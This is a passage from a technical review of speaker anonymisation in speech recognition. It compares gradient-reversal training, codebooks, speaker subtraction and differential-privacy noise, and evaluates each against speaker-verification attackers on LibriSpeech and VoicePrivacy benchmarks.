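The encoder consists of convolutional layers followed by five LSTM layers that read the recording both forwards and backwards. Two decoders turn its output into text. One uses CTC, the method that DeepSpeech uses to handle missing timing, and the other uses attention, which weighs all parts of the recording before writing each character. Their losses count equally:

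L_words = 0.5 · L_CTC + 0.5 · L_attention

The speaker classifier has three more LSTM layers and outputs a probability for each of 251 people. Its loss, L_speaker, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right person, summed over all the vectors in the recording.

### Which way each gradient pushes

In speaker-adversarial training, all parts of the network train on the objective L_words − α · L_speaker. The encoder and decoders minimise it, while the classifier maximises it by making L_speaker small, since that term is subtracted.

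Meng, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Invariant Training via Adversarial Learning*, write out the resulting updates for speech. With θ for the parameters of each part and μ for the size of a step, they are:

decoder: θ_d ← θ_d − μ · ∂L_words/∂θ_d

classifier: θ_s ← θ_s − μ · ∂L_speaker/∂θ_s

encoder: θ_e ← θ_e − μ · (∂L_words/∂θ_e − α · ∂L_speaker/∂θ_e)

Subtracting a loss's gradient from a model's parameters lowers that loss. In the encoder's update, the two minus signs in front of the speaker gradient cancel, so the update adds the gradient and moves the encoder in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.

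Standard training software subtracts every gradient, so the gradient reversal layer flips the sign for the encoder. The gradient of L_speaker reaches the classifier's parameters first, with its normal sign. The layer then multiplies it by −α before it reaches the encoder, so subtracting the result adds α times the original gradient to the encoder's parameters.

Suppose that raising one encoder parameter slightly increases L_words at a rate of 0.2 and L_speaker at a rate of 0.5. The value of α then decides which way the parameter moves:

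| α | Combined gradient | Parameter moves | Transcription | Speaker classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | down | improves | improves |
| 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 | up, slightly | gets slightly worse | gets slightly worse |
| 2 | 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 | up, a lot | gets worse | gets much worse |

This objective is flawed because L_speaker has no upper limit. A classifier that guesses evenly among 251 people gives the right one a probability of 1/251. An encoder can lower that probability, and so raise the loss, by making the classifier confidently wrong, but that doesn't hide anyone. If the encoder makes Anna's recordings look like Ben's and Ben's look like Anna's, the classifier always names the wrong person, and an attacker can identify both speakers by swapping the names.

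Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, found that training with plain gradient reversal was unstable and gave a poor balance between anonymity and accuracy. They trained the encoder to bring the classifier's loss close to that of random guessing instead:

minimise L_words + α · | loss from guessing − L_speaker |

Their main tasks were recognising handwritten digits and judging sentiment, so their first term was the loss on those tasks. Srivastava and colleagues took the idea of a speaker classifier from this work but kept plain reversal. To deal with the swapping problem, they instead froze the encoder after training and trained the classifier for five more passes through the data, so that it could adapt to the frozen encoder.

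### Speaker invariance for better transcripts

Researchers had already used this kind of training to improve transcription. A recogniser that is less sensitive to differences between voices should transcribe new speakers more accurately. Meng and colleagues trained one on noisy recordings from places such as buses and cafés, using 87 speakers. The word error rate on real recordings of other people fell from 17.84% to 16.95%.

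They also plotted the network's internal vectors for the vowel "ah" as spoken by two men and two women. Before the training, each speaker's vectors formed a separate group, and afterwards the groups overlapped. However, all four speakers came from the training set, so the plot is weak evidence of how well the network hides speakers outside that set. A two-dimensional plot can also leave out differences that a classifier would find in the full vectors.

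In *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018) compared gradient reversal with multi-task training, which adds the speaker loss instead of subtracting it and so encourages the encoder to keep speaker information. The two methods still gave almost the same result with 283 speakers reading newspaper text. The word error rate on the test set was 5.9% without a speaker loss and between 5.6% and 5.9% across the versions of the two methods. Neither method helped on the development set. Adi and colleagues suggest that both may act as a mild constraint that prevents overfitting.

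Adi and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the speaker from different layers of an ordinary recogniser, and found this harder in deeper layers. They reasoned that if a classifier cannot learn to name the speaker from a representation, the representation does not contain that information, or at least not in a form useful for the intended task. Whether the information is absent or just in an unusable form hardly matters for transcription, but an attacker can use it in other ways. They did not test speaker verification.

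### The experiment

Srivastava and colleagues first trained the recogniser on about 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. They then trained the speaker classifier on a 100-hour part with 251 speakers, so that the encoder would train against a strong classifier from the start. Finally, they trained the two together on that part for 15 passes, with α set to 0, 0.5 or 2. The version with α = 0 is an ordinary recogniser with the same amount of training, so it is a fair baseline.

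The closed-set test used two recordings from each of the 251 people, 502 in total, all held out of training. The classifier therefore had to identify speakers it was trained on from new recordings.

The separate attacker was an x-vector speaker verification system. In such a system, a network learns to identify many speakers, and one of its layers provides a vector for each recording. A statistical model then scores how likely two vectors are to come from the same person. Srivastava and colleagues trained a new attacker for each representation, using about 374,000 utterances drawn from the full training set, with added noise, music and echo. This assumes that the attacker has a copy of the encoder, which is realistic because the company would install it on every user's device.

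The test used 29 speakers, 13 men and 16 women, none of whom were in the training data. The attacker had one minute of enrolment speech from each. Judging by the numbers of pairs, each trial recording was probably compared only with enrolled speakers of the same sex. If so, the attacker gained nothing from telling men and women apart.

| | Mel features | Ordinary recogniser (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
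|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set accuracy, 251 known speakers | 93.1% | 46.3% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| EER, 29 new speakers | 5.72% | 23.07% | 21.97% | 19.56% |
| EER, men only | 3.34% | 19.38% | 18.26% | 16.26% |
| EER, women only | 7.48% | 26.46% | 24.45% | 22.45% |
| Word error rate | – | 10.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A representation that hid the speaker perfectly would give an accuracy of about 0.4% (1 in 251) and an EER of 50%. Speaker-adversarial training nearly succeeded when measured by accuracy, although 2.5% is still about six times chance. It did not improve the EER, because the attacker made fewer errors than before. Users would also have seen about 15% more transcription errors.

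If an attacker's similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, an EER can be roughly converted into how often the attacker would pick the right person out of 251. For the ordinary recogniser, the EER corresponds to about 10% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the classifier. After speaker-adversarial training, the EER of 19.56% corresponds to about 15%, compared with 2.5% for the classifier. The training therefore made the classifier much less accurate than the similarity-based attacker, although it had been much more accurate before.

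Srivastava and colleagues also used the silhouette score to measure how well the attacker's vectors for ten speakers cluster by speaker. The score is positive when recordings lie closer to others by the same speaker than to those of the nearest other speaker. It was 0.14 for mel features and −0.17 for the ordinary recogniser. Speaker-adversarial training raised the recogniser's score to −0.05 at α = 0.5 and −0.09 at α = 2. This supports the finding that the training made people easier to recognise, although the two measures disagree on which setting made them easiest to recognise: α = 0.5 by silhouette score, α = 2 by EER.

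### What ordinary training removes

The largest gain in privacy came from training the encoder only to transcribe speech, before any speaker classifier was added. This halved the closed-set accuracy and quadrupled the EER. Because the network has to produce the same text whoever is speaking, it may discard some of the differences between voices.

Speakers also become harder to identify in the deeper layers of similar recognisers. *What does a network layer hear?* (2019) describes an experiment that reconstructed speech from a recogniser's hidden layers. The recogniser combined convolutional and LSTM layers, like the encoder of Srivastava and colleagues, and speaker verification made more errors on the speech reconstructed from each deeper layer. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) reports that a classifier's accuracy at identifying speakers fell towards chance in a recogniser's deepest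 layers.

But not every recogniser hides the speaker. Champion (2023), in *Anonymizing Speech*, again used LibriSpeech test recordings and measured an EER of 3.7% on standard spectral features and only 6.7% on a representation from near the end of a different recogniser. In the 20-speaker test by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on Whisper's last layer was only 5.5 percentage points below its peak in the third layer. A developer therefore cannot assume that a recogniser hides the speaker just because its only task is transcription.

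Part of the apparent gain may also reflect a weaker attacker. X-vector systems, which engineers developed for spectral features, may be worse at using a recogniser's vectors. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that speaker information becomes harder to use in later layers. In a test with 98 speakers, they compressed WavLM's vectors to 32 numbers each. Accuracy hardly changed at the first layer (95.8%) but fell from about 76% to 62.7% at the last. The remaining speaker information in the last layer seems to be spread over more dimensions, so an attacker might need a better method or more data to exploit it.

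### How a classifier can fail while the information remains

Information theory explains why a failing classifier proves so little. Let S be the speaker and Z the representation. The entropy H(S) measures, in bits, how uncertain an attacker is about the speaker before seeing any data. For 251 equally likely people, it is

H(S) = log₂ 251 ≈ 7.97 bits

The mutual information I(Z;S) is the amount by which the representation reduces that uncertainty:

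I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

Here H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about the speaker that remains after making the best possible use of Z. If the representation hid the speaker perfectly, the mutual information would be zero.

Nobody can compute H(S|Z) directly, because it depends on the true probability p of each speaker given the representation. A classifier supplies only an estimate, q. Its average loss on new recordings, the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

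cross-entropy = H(S|Z) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as H(S|Z), which gives

I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − cross-entropy

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives it for classifiers that read a network's representations. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) points out that the two sides of the bound are equal when the classifier's probabilities match the true ones.

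The bound limits the mutual information only from below. If a classifier succeeds, the representation must contain speaker information. If it fails, the information may be absent or the classifier may be bad at finding it. Speaker-adversarial training raises the classifier's cross-entropy, which lowers the right-hand side of the bound, but the mutual information on the left does not necessarily fall.

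Srivastava and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy rather than its cross-entropy, but Fano's inequality gives a similar minimum from accuracy. The mel features contain at least 7.1 bits of information about the speaker, and the ordinary recogniser's representation contains at least 2.7. For α = 2 the minimum is only 0.04 bits, so the classifier's accuracy is consistent with any amount from 0.04 to 7.97 bits.

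A small example shows how the two quantities can differ. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. In Anna's recordings the two numbers are always equal, and in Ben's they are always opposite. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Each number is positive equally often for both people, so the classifier minimizes its loss by giving each person a probability of 50%. Its cross-entropy is then one bit, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the representation contains any information about the speaker. But an attacker who multiplies the two numbers gets +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben every time.

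An encoder trained against a linear classifier could fool it by scrambling identity in this way. The LSTM classifier that Srivastava and colleagues used could learn to identify speakers despite this scrambling, but a large encoder might find a more complicated scrambling that defeats the LSTM too. The theory behind gradient reversal has the same limitation. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* measures the difference between two sets of vectors by how well the best classifier of a given type can separate them. A more powerful type of classifier can easily separate some sets that the given type cannot.

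Mutual information can also exaggerate the danger. Pimentel and colleagues show that if a language model gives every sentence a different set of vectors, those vectors contain all the information in the sentence. By the same argument, an encoder that gives every recording a different output keeps all the speaker information by this measure, even if no realistic attacker could extract it. Privacy depends on what an attacker can do with the available data and computing power, and the best way to estimate that is to build the strongest attacker possible.

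### Known voices and new ones

The classifier may have failed because it was weak, or the encoder may have learned to hide only the 251 people in its training data. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran experiments on tweets that help to distinguish these problems. They trained an encoder to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative, and trained it against a classifier that guessed the author's race. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on language and location.)

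By the end of training, the classifier was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it was right 56.0% of the time. The encoder had kept changing while the first classifier trained, but it was fixed for the second. On tweets not used to train the encoder, the new classifier's accuracy rose to 59.7%.

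Overfitting alone can't explain these results. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested new classifiers entirely on the encoder's own training tweets, and the classifiers recovered race, gender or age 58% to 64% of the time. The information therefore remained even in the examples used to train the encoder to hide it.

The speech experiment doesn't separate the two problems. The five extra passes trained the speaker classifier against a fixed encoder, but started from the parameters it had at the end of adversarial training rather than from scratch. Compared with that classifier, the verification attacker had a different design, was trained on much more speech from many more people, and worked on new speakers with a minute of enrolment speech each.

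Testing the x-vector attacker on the 251 known speakers would help find the cause. If it recognised them well, the classifier was too weak. If it failed on them but succeeded on strangers, the encoder had learned to hide only those speakers. Tura-Vecino, Maji and colleagues (2025) warn about the second possibility in *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning*. They say gradient reversal cannot guarantee protection for new speakers because the classifier learns from a limited set of people, so they also add random noise during training as a safeguard.

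### Why did it fail?

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have been too small or trained on too few speakers, that identifying speakers may be the wrong task for it, or that α may have had the wrong value.

Their own results give little support to the last suggestion. The EER fell when α rose from 0 to 0.5 and again when it rose to 2, so a larger value doesn't look promising, although this is based on only two settings. In the text experiments, Elazar and Goldberg tried weights from 0.5 to 5. Some helped on some tasks, but none stopped the leak, and at 5 sentiment prediction was no better than chance.

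The classifier's size is not an obvious problem either. A classifier of the same design could tell 251 speakers apart with 93.1% accuracy from the mel features of undisguised speech. It might still be too small to undo the encoder's scrambling. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged their classifier's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, which reduced the leak of gender but not of race. Training against five classifiers at once reduced the accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn its main task.

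The number of speakers in training is a more plausible explanation than the difference between naming people and comparing pairs of recordings. The x-vector network also learns by naming people, and its vectors work well for people who were not in its training data. Learning to name people can therefore teach a network what distinguishes voices in general, provided that the training data includes enough voices.

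Champion later changed several of these factors together, using 1,417 speakers, a loss that pushes speakers further apart, and a schedule that repeatedly let the classifier catch up. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 4.2%. But for an attacker using speech rebuilt from the representation, the EER hardly changed, going from 8.7% to 7.8% on LibriSpeech and from 10.8% to 11.8% on another dataset. This makes a simple shortage of speakers a less likely explanation, although the test differs from the 2019 one because the attacker worked on rebuilt speech.

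Champion suggests that the encoder may learn to add a kind of noise that makes one classifier fail, much as an adversarial example does. The comparison fits the evidence that perturbations computed on one model often fail on another. An encoder trained against a single classifier may fool that classifier without removing the information other systems use to recognise a voice.

### Which protection was an illusion?

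The test set had only 997 same-speaker pairs. If these were independent, an error rate of about 20% would have a margin of roughly 2.5 percentage points either way. But the pairs come from only 29 enrolled people, so they are not independent and the real margin is wider. The EER fell for both men and women at each increase in α, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Srivastava and colleagues report only one result for each setting. The evidence that speaker-adversarial training failed to add protection is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced protection. If the encoder had hidden new speakers as well as the 2.5% accuracy suggests, the EER would have risen to nearly 50%, far outside any plausible margin.

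The results also come from one encoder design and one collection of English audiobooks, LibriSpeech. Champion notes that its readers recorded long sessions in a consistent reading style, which a verification system can learn to exploit. The attacker might do worse on short commands spoken in a noisy kitchen, with or without speaker-adversarial training.

The subtitle of the 2019 paper asks whether privacy from this kind of training is "Reality or Illusion?", and the results support "illusion" in a narrow sense. Closed-set accuracy fell from 46.3% to 2.5%, but new speakers gained no extra anonymity against a separately trained attacker. The encoder still gave some protection, since the attacker's error rate was more than three times as high as on mel features. However, that protection came from ordinary recognition training, and an attacker with an EER of about 20% can still learn a great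 deal about who is speaking. The results don't rule out speaker-adversarial training altogether, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude only that it "does not immediately generalize" to produce anonymous representations.

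## Have later representations hidden the speaker better?

The attacker that exposed the weakness of speaker-adversarial training in 2019 was trained on the finished encoder's output and worked on speakers who were not in the encoder's training data. Since then, researchers have tried stronger speaker classifiers, small codebooks, subtraction and random noise. Codebooks and noise clearly hindered an attacker of that kind, but they also increased transcription errors. The evidence for stronger classifiers and subtraction is still mostly closed-set accuracy, which was misleading in 2019.

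### Stronger speaker classifiers

In *Anonymizing Speech*, using more speakers and a tougher loss hardly changed the EER. In *On-Device Speaker Anonymization of Acoustic Embeddings for ASR*, Jalal, Peso Parada and colleagues (2023) changed the classifier's position instead. In their design, a phone or watch runs the first few layers of the recogniser, and the cloud runs the rest. The recogniser has 13.3 million parameters, a tenth as many as the 2019 encoder, and the gradient reversal layer can be placed after any of its layers.

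To measure the leak, they trained a synthesiser to turn a layer's vectors back into sound, then used a speaker classifier to identify who was talking. The recordings came from LibriSpeech.

| Gradient reversal after | Speaker accuracy, layer 3 | Speaker accuracy, layer 5 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 86.6% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| Layer 1 | 73.9% | 42.9% | 5.6% |
| Layer 3 | 64.6% | 14.8% | 5.8% |
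| Layer 10 | 68.8% | 70.2% | 5.5% |

With reversal after layer 3, speaker identification accuracy at that layer fell by 22 percentage points. Transcription improved slightly, except on LibriSpeech's harder test recordings, where the word error rate rose from 16.3% to 17.6%. Reversal after layer 1 or layer 10 made speakers much easier to identify at layer 5 than in the ordinary recogniser. Reversal after layer 10 does not require the encoder to remove the voice by layer 5. A device that sends vectors from the wrong layer could therefore leak more than one with no protection.

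The test speakers were new to the encoder, but the classifier had been trained on all of them. Jalal and colleagues did not run speaker verification or report retraining the classifier on the rebuilt sound. In one setting, the classifier's accuracy was 0.4%. If it was choosing among the 40 speakers in that part of LibriSpeech, guessing would have given 2.5%, so the classifier may simply have been unsuited to the rebuilt sound.

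Tura-Vecino and colleagues, at Amazon, used a speaker classifier with a margin loss, which requires the correct speaker's score to exceed every other score by a fixed amount. Gradient reversal alone badly damaged the content, because the easiest way to defeat a speaker classifier is to destroy as much information as possible. So they also trained the representation to resemble a middle layer of HuBERT, passed it through a codebook and added noise. They turned the noise off after training, so it may improve what the encoder learns but gives the final representation no formal guarantee.

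### A small codebook

Vector quantisation replaces each vector h from the encoder with the nearest entry in a codebook e₁, …, e_V:

q = the entry eᵢ with the smallest ‖h − eᵢ‖²

Suppose the codebook contains (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Anna's "ah" produces the vector (3.6, 0.5) and Ben's produces (4.3, −0.4). Both become (4, 0), and the difference between the two voices disappears. But if Anna's vector were (1.9, 0) and Ben's (2.1, 0), they would become (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the difference would survive, much enlarged. (A perturbation that pushes a vector across such a boundary has the same effect.)

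The network learns the codebook while it learns to transcribe. Choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training uses the straight-through estimator, as Carlini and Wagner did for MP3 compression. Two extra loss terms pull the entries towards the vectors they replace and the vectors towards their entries. Because the codebook has few entries, the network has to use them for the sounds needed for transcription.

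Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Speech Representation Learning using Vector Quantization*, tested the vectors that a device would send. They trained an x-vector attacker on the quantised vectors of 1,172 LibriSpeech speakers and tested it on 29 new speakers, with the same numbers of pairs as the 2019 experiment.

| Codebook entries | EER, women | EER, men | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
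|---|---|---|---|---|
| No codebook | 9.3% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| 1,024 | 17.9% | 18.3% | 7.2% | 24.7% |
| 128 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 8.5% | 28.5% |
| 32 | 25.6% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 31.4% |
| 16 | 30.0% | 32.4% | 15.9% | 42.5% |

Here, unlike in 2019, the protection held against a retrained attacker and for unseen speakers. But a codebook of 128 entries increased transcription errors by almost half, and one of 16 nearly tripled them while still leaving the EER well below 50%.

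The EER of about 22% with a 128-entry codebook is no higher than the 23% that Srivastava and colleagues measured on an ordinary recogniser with no protection. The encoders and attackers differ, so the two figures cannot be used to judge which system is safer. The reliable finding is that the encoder hid the speaker better with a codebook than without one.

A codebook doesn't limit information enough to rule out identifying the speaker either. Each choice among 16 entries can carry 4 bits, so 100 vectors can carry 400 bits, about fifty times the number needed to identify one of 251 people. The protection depends on the network using those bits to encode words rather than the speaker's identity.

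Later that year, Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022), in *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?*, suggested that the errors came from too few layers before the codebook. They put a large wav2vec 2.0 model in front of the codebook, then used the quantised vectors and the speaker's pitch to rebuild every recording in one common voice. They retrained both the attacker and the recogniser on rebuilt speech and tested on new speakers from LibriSpeech and from VCTK, a collection of short read sentences.

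| Speech | LibriSpeech EER | LibriSpeech word error rate | VCTK EER | VCTK word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Rebuilt, no codebook | 7.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt, 48 entries | 17.5% | 4.5% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| Rebuilt, 48 entries, noise added to pitch | 23.4% | 4.6% | 40.8% | 10.3% |

With the better encoder, the codebook raised word error rate on LibriSpeech by only 0.7 percentage points. The last row shows that much of the remaining speaker information leaked through the pitch, which bypasses the codebook. Champion and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, but add that separating voice from words remains hard in noisy or multilingual speech, and that noise in the pitch makes speech sound less natural. The organisers of the VoicePrivacy challenge later used the quantised design for two baseline systems, described in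 *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024).

### Subtracting the speaker

Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, leave the encoder as it is and subtract an estimate of the speaker from its output. They assume that each vector s is a sum:

s = Aᵀd + b + η

Here d is a summary of the speaker's voice in 128 numbers, computed from the same recording by a speaker verification network. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for everyone, and η is whatever remains. Ruggiero and colleagues found A and b by least squares on the LibriSpeech training data, using vectors from layer 15 of WavLM. To protect a new recording, a device computes d and sends only

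η = s − Aᵀd − b

This takes little compute because no network needs further training. But the method subtracts the same amount from every vector in a recording, so it removes roughly the speaker's average offset and leaves differences in how people produce particular sounds. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for Anna's "s" and 3 for her "ah", while Ben's values are 0 and 4. If the two sounds are equally common, both speakers average 2, so the method has no average difference to remove. An attacker can still tell them apart from the "s" sounds alone.

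The main evidence that the representation hides the speaker is closed-set accuracy. Ruggiero and colleagues took 1,285 recordings of ten LibriSpeech speakers, none of them used to fit A and b, and trained a new classifier on each representation. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 55.7%. They also plotted the vectors of five speakers, which no longer formed separate groups. They did not run speaker verification on the representation.

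The 55.7% accuracy is more than five times the 10% expected from guessing, so even this test shows that much of the speaker's identity remains, as Ruggiero and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy also depends on the network that supplies d, and it stayed between about 66% and 74% with two others.

Ruggiero and colleagues used only a ready-made verification network to measure how similar the converted speech was to the original speaker. Subtraction lowered the similarity somewhat, from 52.8 to 47.6 for one target voice. Whisper's word error rate on that speech fell from 4.6% to 3.8%. They tested 60 sentences per voice and did not report a word error rate for transcribing the representation directly.

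### Noise with a guarantee

An EER describes one attacker, and a better one may come along. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker can learn from the output. A procedure M that uses random noise is ε-differentially private if, for any two recordings x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks Anna and Ben are equally likely to have made a recording. After seeing the output, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure of either if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 10, the limit is 99.995%, which guarantees almost no protection.

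Shamsabadi, Vauquier and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization*, applied this to a recogniser's vectors, one for every 10 milliseconds of speech. They scaled each vector so that the absolute values of its 256 entries add up to 1. Two such vectors can differ by at most 2 in total, so adding Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to every entry gives ε-differential privacy for one vector. At ε = 1, the noise on a single entry averages 2 in size, twice the absolute values of all 256 entries combined. Adding noise to the features of an already trained recogniser ruined transcription, so they trained the recogniser with the noise in place. They treated pitch similarly.

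The guarantee is much weaker for a whole recording, because the privacy budgets (ε) of its vectors add up. Recordings in one part of LibriSpeech average 743 frames, so a budget of 1 per frame gives an average recording a budget of 743, and the factor e^ε exceeds 10³²². Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, rightly call such a budget uninformative.

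The noise also does not change the timing. The output is as long as the input, and stretches without pitch stay where they were. Recordings of different lengths are therefore easy to tell apart, whatever the privacy budget, so the guarantee can apply only between recordings with the same timing. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that speech rate may reveal a little about the speaker.

In practice the noise still made speakers harder to identify. A classifier trained on the noisy vectors of 921 LibriSpeech speakers identified them with 14% accuracy at ε = 1, down from 97%, while the word error rate rose from 5% to 6%. That accuracy, measured in a closed-set test, is still about 130 times that of guessing. For verification, Shamsabadi and colleagues rebuilt the speech in other voices, retrained the attacker on the rebuilt speech and tested it on 29 new LibriSpeech speakers.

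| Budget (per frame for the vectors, per recording for pitch) | EER | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 14.6% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 24.2% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 7.8% |

Even a budget of 100 per frame, which guarantees nothing, raised the EER by almost 10 percentage points. The noise seems to work much like a codebook, by limiting how much detail each vector can carry. The protection in the table therefore depends on the chosen attacker as much as the codebook's does.

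Tsaprazlis and colleagues avoided adding up budgets by applying the budget only once per recording or once per speaker. In their system, Whisper transcribes the speech and a synthesiser reads out the transcript in a voice described by a single vector. Adding noise to that vector hid the speaker poorly. Lowering the budget below about 2,600 did not raise the EER further, probably because the noise had already made the synthesiser produce generic speech. Near that budget, an attacker who accepted only 1% of different-speaker pairs still recognised 20% to 30% of same-speaker pairs.

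Choosing a different real voice worked much better. The system compares the speaker's vector u with those of 527 public donors and picks donor j at random, with

probability proportional to exp( (ε/4) · cos(c_j, u) )

where c_j is the donor's vector. The cosine lies between −1 and 1, so at ε = 1 the most similar donor is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely as the least similar one. On VCTK, the EER stayed near 50% for budgets up to about 100, and the word error rate stayed below 8%.

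This guarantee is meaningful at small budgets, but it covers only the choice of voice. The near-50% EER is not comparable to the 30% that Shamsabadi and colleagues measured, because Tsaprazlis and colleagues did not retrain their verification system on the synthetic speech. The method also suits sharing speech collections better than it suits cloud transcription, because a phone that can already transcribe the user's speech could send only the text.

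### Encoders built for other sounds

Some devices use encoders meant to recognise alarms, coughs or breaking glass, and send the resulting vectors to the cloud. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027), an audit that appeared in November 2026, tested whether four such encoders also reveal who is talking nearby. A simple classifier received one two-second clip from each of five people and then had to identify them in new clips.

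| Encoder | Speaker accuracy (guessing: 20%) | Gender accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 72% | 100% |
| PANNs | 52% | 83% |
| AST | 51% | 88% |
| YAMNet | 43% | 73% |

These encoders leak information about the speaker's voice, although nobody designed them to describe speakers. But the audit used only 100 clips from Common Voice, and the same five people could appear in both the training and test data for gender. The gender classifier may therefore have learned to recognise those people. Gong and Poellabauer's ten voices raised the same problem. The classifier was trained on each encoder's own vectors, but the audit did not require it to classify speakers absent from the training data. There is no word error rate because the encoders do not transcribe speech.

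### What identity shares with the rest of speech

In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (February 2026), Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag took on the opposite task of keeping the speaker's identity while hiding gender, age and accent. They used English recordings of 11,209 people from Common Voice, with different people in the training, validation and test groups. A low EER is the goal here because the vectors are for speaker verification.

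They first trained the encoder against classifiers for the three traits. A newly trained linear probe identified gender 89.7% of the time without this training and 67.5% of the time with the strongest version. These accuracies are hard to interpret because four fifths of the speakers were men, so a probe that always output "male" would be right about 80% of the time. Over the range of strengths they tried, the EER worsened from 23.8% to 40.1%. The training did little to hide age or accent, and a nonlinear probe even identified accent more often afterward, about 41% of the time compared with 30% before.

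Olijslager and colleagues then tried a bottleneck that splits each vector into one part for the traits and a remainder for identity, and penalises correlation between them. Accuracy in predicting gender from the remainder fell to between 58% and 70%, but the EER rose to between 41% and 69%, so the remainder was nearly useless for recognising anyone. Gender, age and accent are part of what distinguishes voices, so hiding identity means hiding them too, and some of them are tied to the message.

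Pitch alone, for example, let a classifier in experiments by Shamsabadi and colleagues pick the right speaker out of 921 candidates 37% of the time. But a rising pitch can turn a statement into a question, and a service that responds to a caller's mood also needs the intonation. A system that only transcribes speech could discard more of the pitch information.

Accent is harder to separate from the words. Some English speakers say "bath" with the vowel of "cat", others with the vowel of "father". A codebook that records sounds accurately will use different entries for the two vowels, and the sequence of entries reveals the accent. To hide the accent, the encoder would have to identify the word before sending anything, which means doing more of the speech recognition on the device.

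Word choice sets a limit that no encoder can avoid. Let W be the words, S the speaker and Z the representation. If the server can recover the words exactly from Z, then Z must reveal at least as much about the speaker as the words do:

I(Z;S) ≥ I(W;S)

The words "turn on the kitchen light" reveal almost nothing about who said them, but an hour of dictation may contain enough favourite phrases to identify the speaker. Tsaprazlis and colleagues leave the transcript unchanged and state that their guarantee does not cover an attacker who reads it.

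## How much protection remains when the attacker adapts?

Most of the EERs for codebooks and noise came from verification systems retrained on the protected speech but not otherwise tailored to the protection. Attackers who do tailor their systems recognise speakers far more often. Against seven leading systems for disguising voices, the standard attacker of 2024 had EERs of 27% to 43%. By March 2026, a stronger attacker had reduced these to 7% to 26%.

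### What the attacker knows

Most of this evidence comes from the VoicePrivacy challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2020. The organisers treat privacy as a game between a user and an attacker. The user wants a service to transcribe a recording, and perhaps to recognise the speaker's mood. The user first runs the recording through a voice anonymisation system, which keeps the words but replaces the voice with that of an invented "pseudo-speaker". The attacker has this anonymised trial recording and several enrolment recordings of each candidate speaker, and tries to match the trial recording to a candidate.

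Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, define a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves:

privacy = minimum, over all attackers, of the EER

A published EER is only an upper limit on the protection, because nobody can try every attacker and an untried one could achieve a lower EER.

The first competition, described in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), used three attackers. Suppose someone has recordings of interviews with Anna and wants to know whether she made an anonymous call.

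- An ignorant attacker doesn't know that the caller used an anonymiser, and compares Anna's natural voice with the disguised one.
- A lazy-informed attacker first runs Anna's interviews through the same anonymiser, so that both recordings have had the same treatment, but uses an ordinary verification system.
- A semi-informed attacker also runs many other people's recordings through the anonymiser and trains the verification system on the results, so that it learns which traces of a voice survive.

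Even the semi-informed attacker doesn't know the software's random choices, such as which pseudo-speaker it picked for the call. The 2022 and 2024 competitions scored privacy only against this attacker.

Attackers do much better when they train on anonymised speech. In *DAST*, Arefeen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained the same network in two ways and tested it on B5, a baseline anonymiser that uses a codebook. After training on more than a million ordinary recordings, the network had an EER of 48.9%, which looks like almost perfect privacy. Its EER was 22.8% after training on only about 104,000 recordings processed by B5.

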